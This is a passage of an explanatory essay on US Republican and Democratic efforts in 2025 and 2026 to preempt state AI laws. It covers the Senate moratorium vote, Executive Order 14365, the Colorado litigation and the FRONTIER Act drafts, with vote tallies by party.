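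Cruz tried to present the defeat as partisan. He blamed China, Governor Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that he said wanted states to mandate "woke AI". He did not mention the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him. According to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), the moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta and had the support of Sacks and Kratsios. The tech right had influence in the White House but, as Askonas had predicted, was weaker in Congress.

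### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes lawmakers circulating new language that they hoped to attach to the annual defence bill. Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defence bill is not subject to the Byrd rule, so Republicans could have used it to override state laws directly instead of attaching conditions to grants. But Republicans could not pass it alone, as they could a reconciliation bill. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, including seven from Democrats even if every Republican voted for it.

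This was a better test of Republican loyalty than the July vote because Trump now supported the plan publicly, whereas in the summer Cruz had only relayed his private approval. Bloomberg Government reported that Sanders, Spencer Cox of Utah and DeSantis still criticised the plan, and House Democrats wrote to congressional leaders against it. Congress left preemption out of the defence act and never voted on it separately, so we don't know how many Republicans would have followed Trump.

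On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365 instead. It directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the broadband money. The funding condition was similar to Cruz's but did not need a Senate vote. As Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argued after the signing, an executive order cannot cancel a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law.

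However, pressure can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. The Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026 Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed a weaker replacement. Butler's group said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already been struggling with the law, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason for the change. On 1 July 2026, exactly a year after the Senate vote, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement declaring that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's where they conflict.

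### A bargain in Congress

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Its framework combined preemption with protection for children and measures against rising electricity prices, two issues that worried both parties. House Republican leaders quickly endorsed it. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said the framework would leave the industry as "the Wild West", according to WTOP News' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Blackburn, who now had her own AI bill, called the framework a roadmap. This fits the view that in 2025 she had objected to the terms of preemption more than to preemption itself.

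On 4 June Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, the 269-page draft that later led to the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build AI, while still letting them regulate how people use it. Critics said regulating development mattered most for safety, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). In exchange for the limit on states, the largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and pay for independent audits every six months, and would have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

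The draft used the same casualty threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53, and the same revenue threshold for the developers with the heaviest duties. A Republican was therefore proposing to replace California's law with federal rules with similar definitions and stronger audits. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Trahan's office said the preemption would also cover parts of SB 942, the California labelling bill. Every Assembly Republican who voted on that bill had supported it.

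The draft still met opposition in both parties. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. State legislators who signed a letter against it were almost evenly divided by party, according to Senator Mike Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*. The signatories were self-selected, though, and may not be representative of the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States.

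| Measure | Votes, sponsors or signatories by party | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill with the ten-year ban, May 2025 | For the whole bill: 215 Republicans. Against: 212 Democrats, 2 Republicans | Passed the House |
| Amendment removing the Senate's version, July 2025 | For: 52 Republicans, 47 in the Democratic caucus. Against: 1 Republican | Ended the moratorium |
| Preemption in the defence bill, late 2025 | No separate vote | Left out |
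| State legislators' letter against the June 2026 draft | 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans, 1 independent | Sponsors split the draft into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Led by Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat) | Trahan rewriting it in November |

In September Saxena reported that none of the bills split from the draft had reached the House floor, although Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act kept a narrower form of preemption. As introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting, while exempting laws that protect minors and laws on the use of AI.

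Trahan's rewrite would make the federal rules a minimum. Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while one state allowed three days and another 30. The original bill would have overridden both states' rules. Under what Trahan calls "floor preemption", only the three-day rule would survive. A state law that required faster reports but weaker audits would be harder for courts to judge, because they would have to decide whether it protects people more or less than the federal one.

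A federal minimum would also leave companies with the differing state laws they wanted Congress to remove. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, said some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI.

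Doug Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had called unfixable, debated Schruers and Butler on 1 December. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he wanted states to keep control over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. His position shows that a Republican can oppose a moratorium on state laws and still want Washington to handle catastrophic AI risk. Despite his dispute with the White House, he had beaten a sitting Republican state senator in a June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce his AI bill.

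Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' new majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Democrats will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Obernolte's decision on Trahan's changes may be an early sign of whether Republicans will supply those votes. Republicans who wanted a national standard when their party controlled Congress may be less eager for one that Democrats write.
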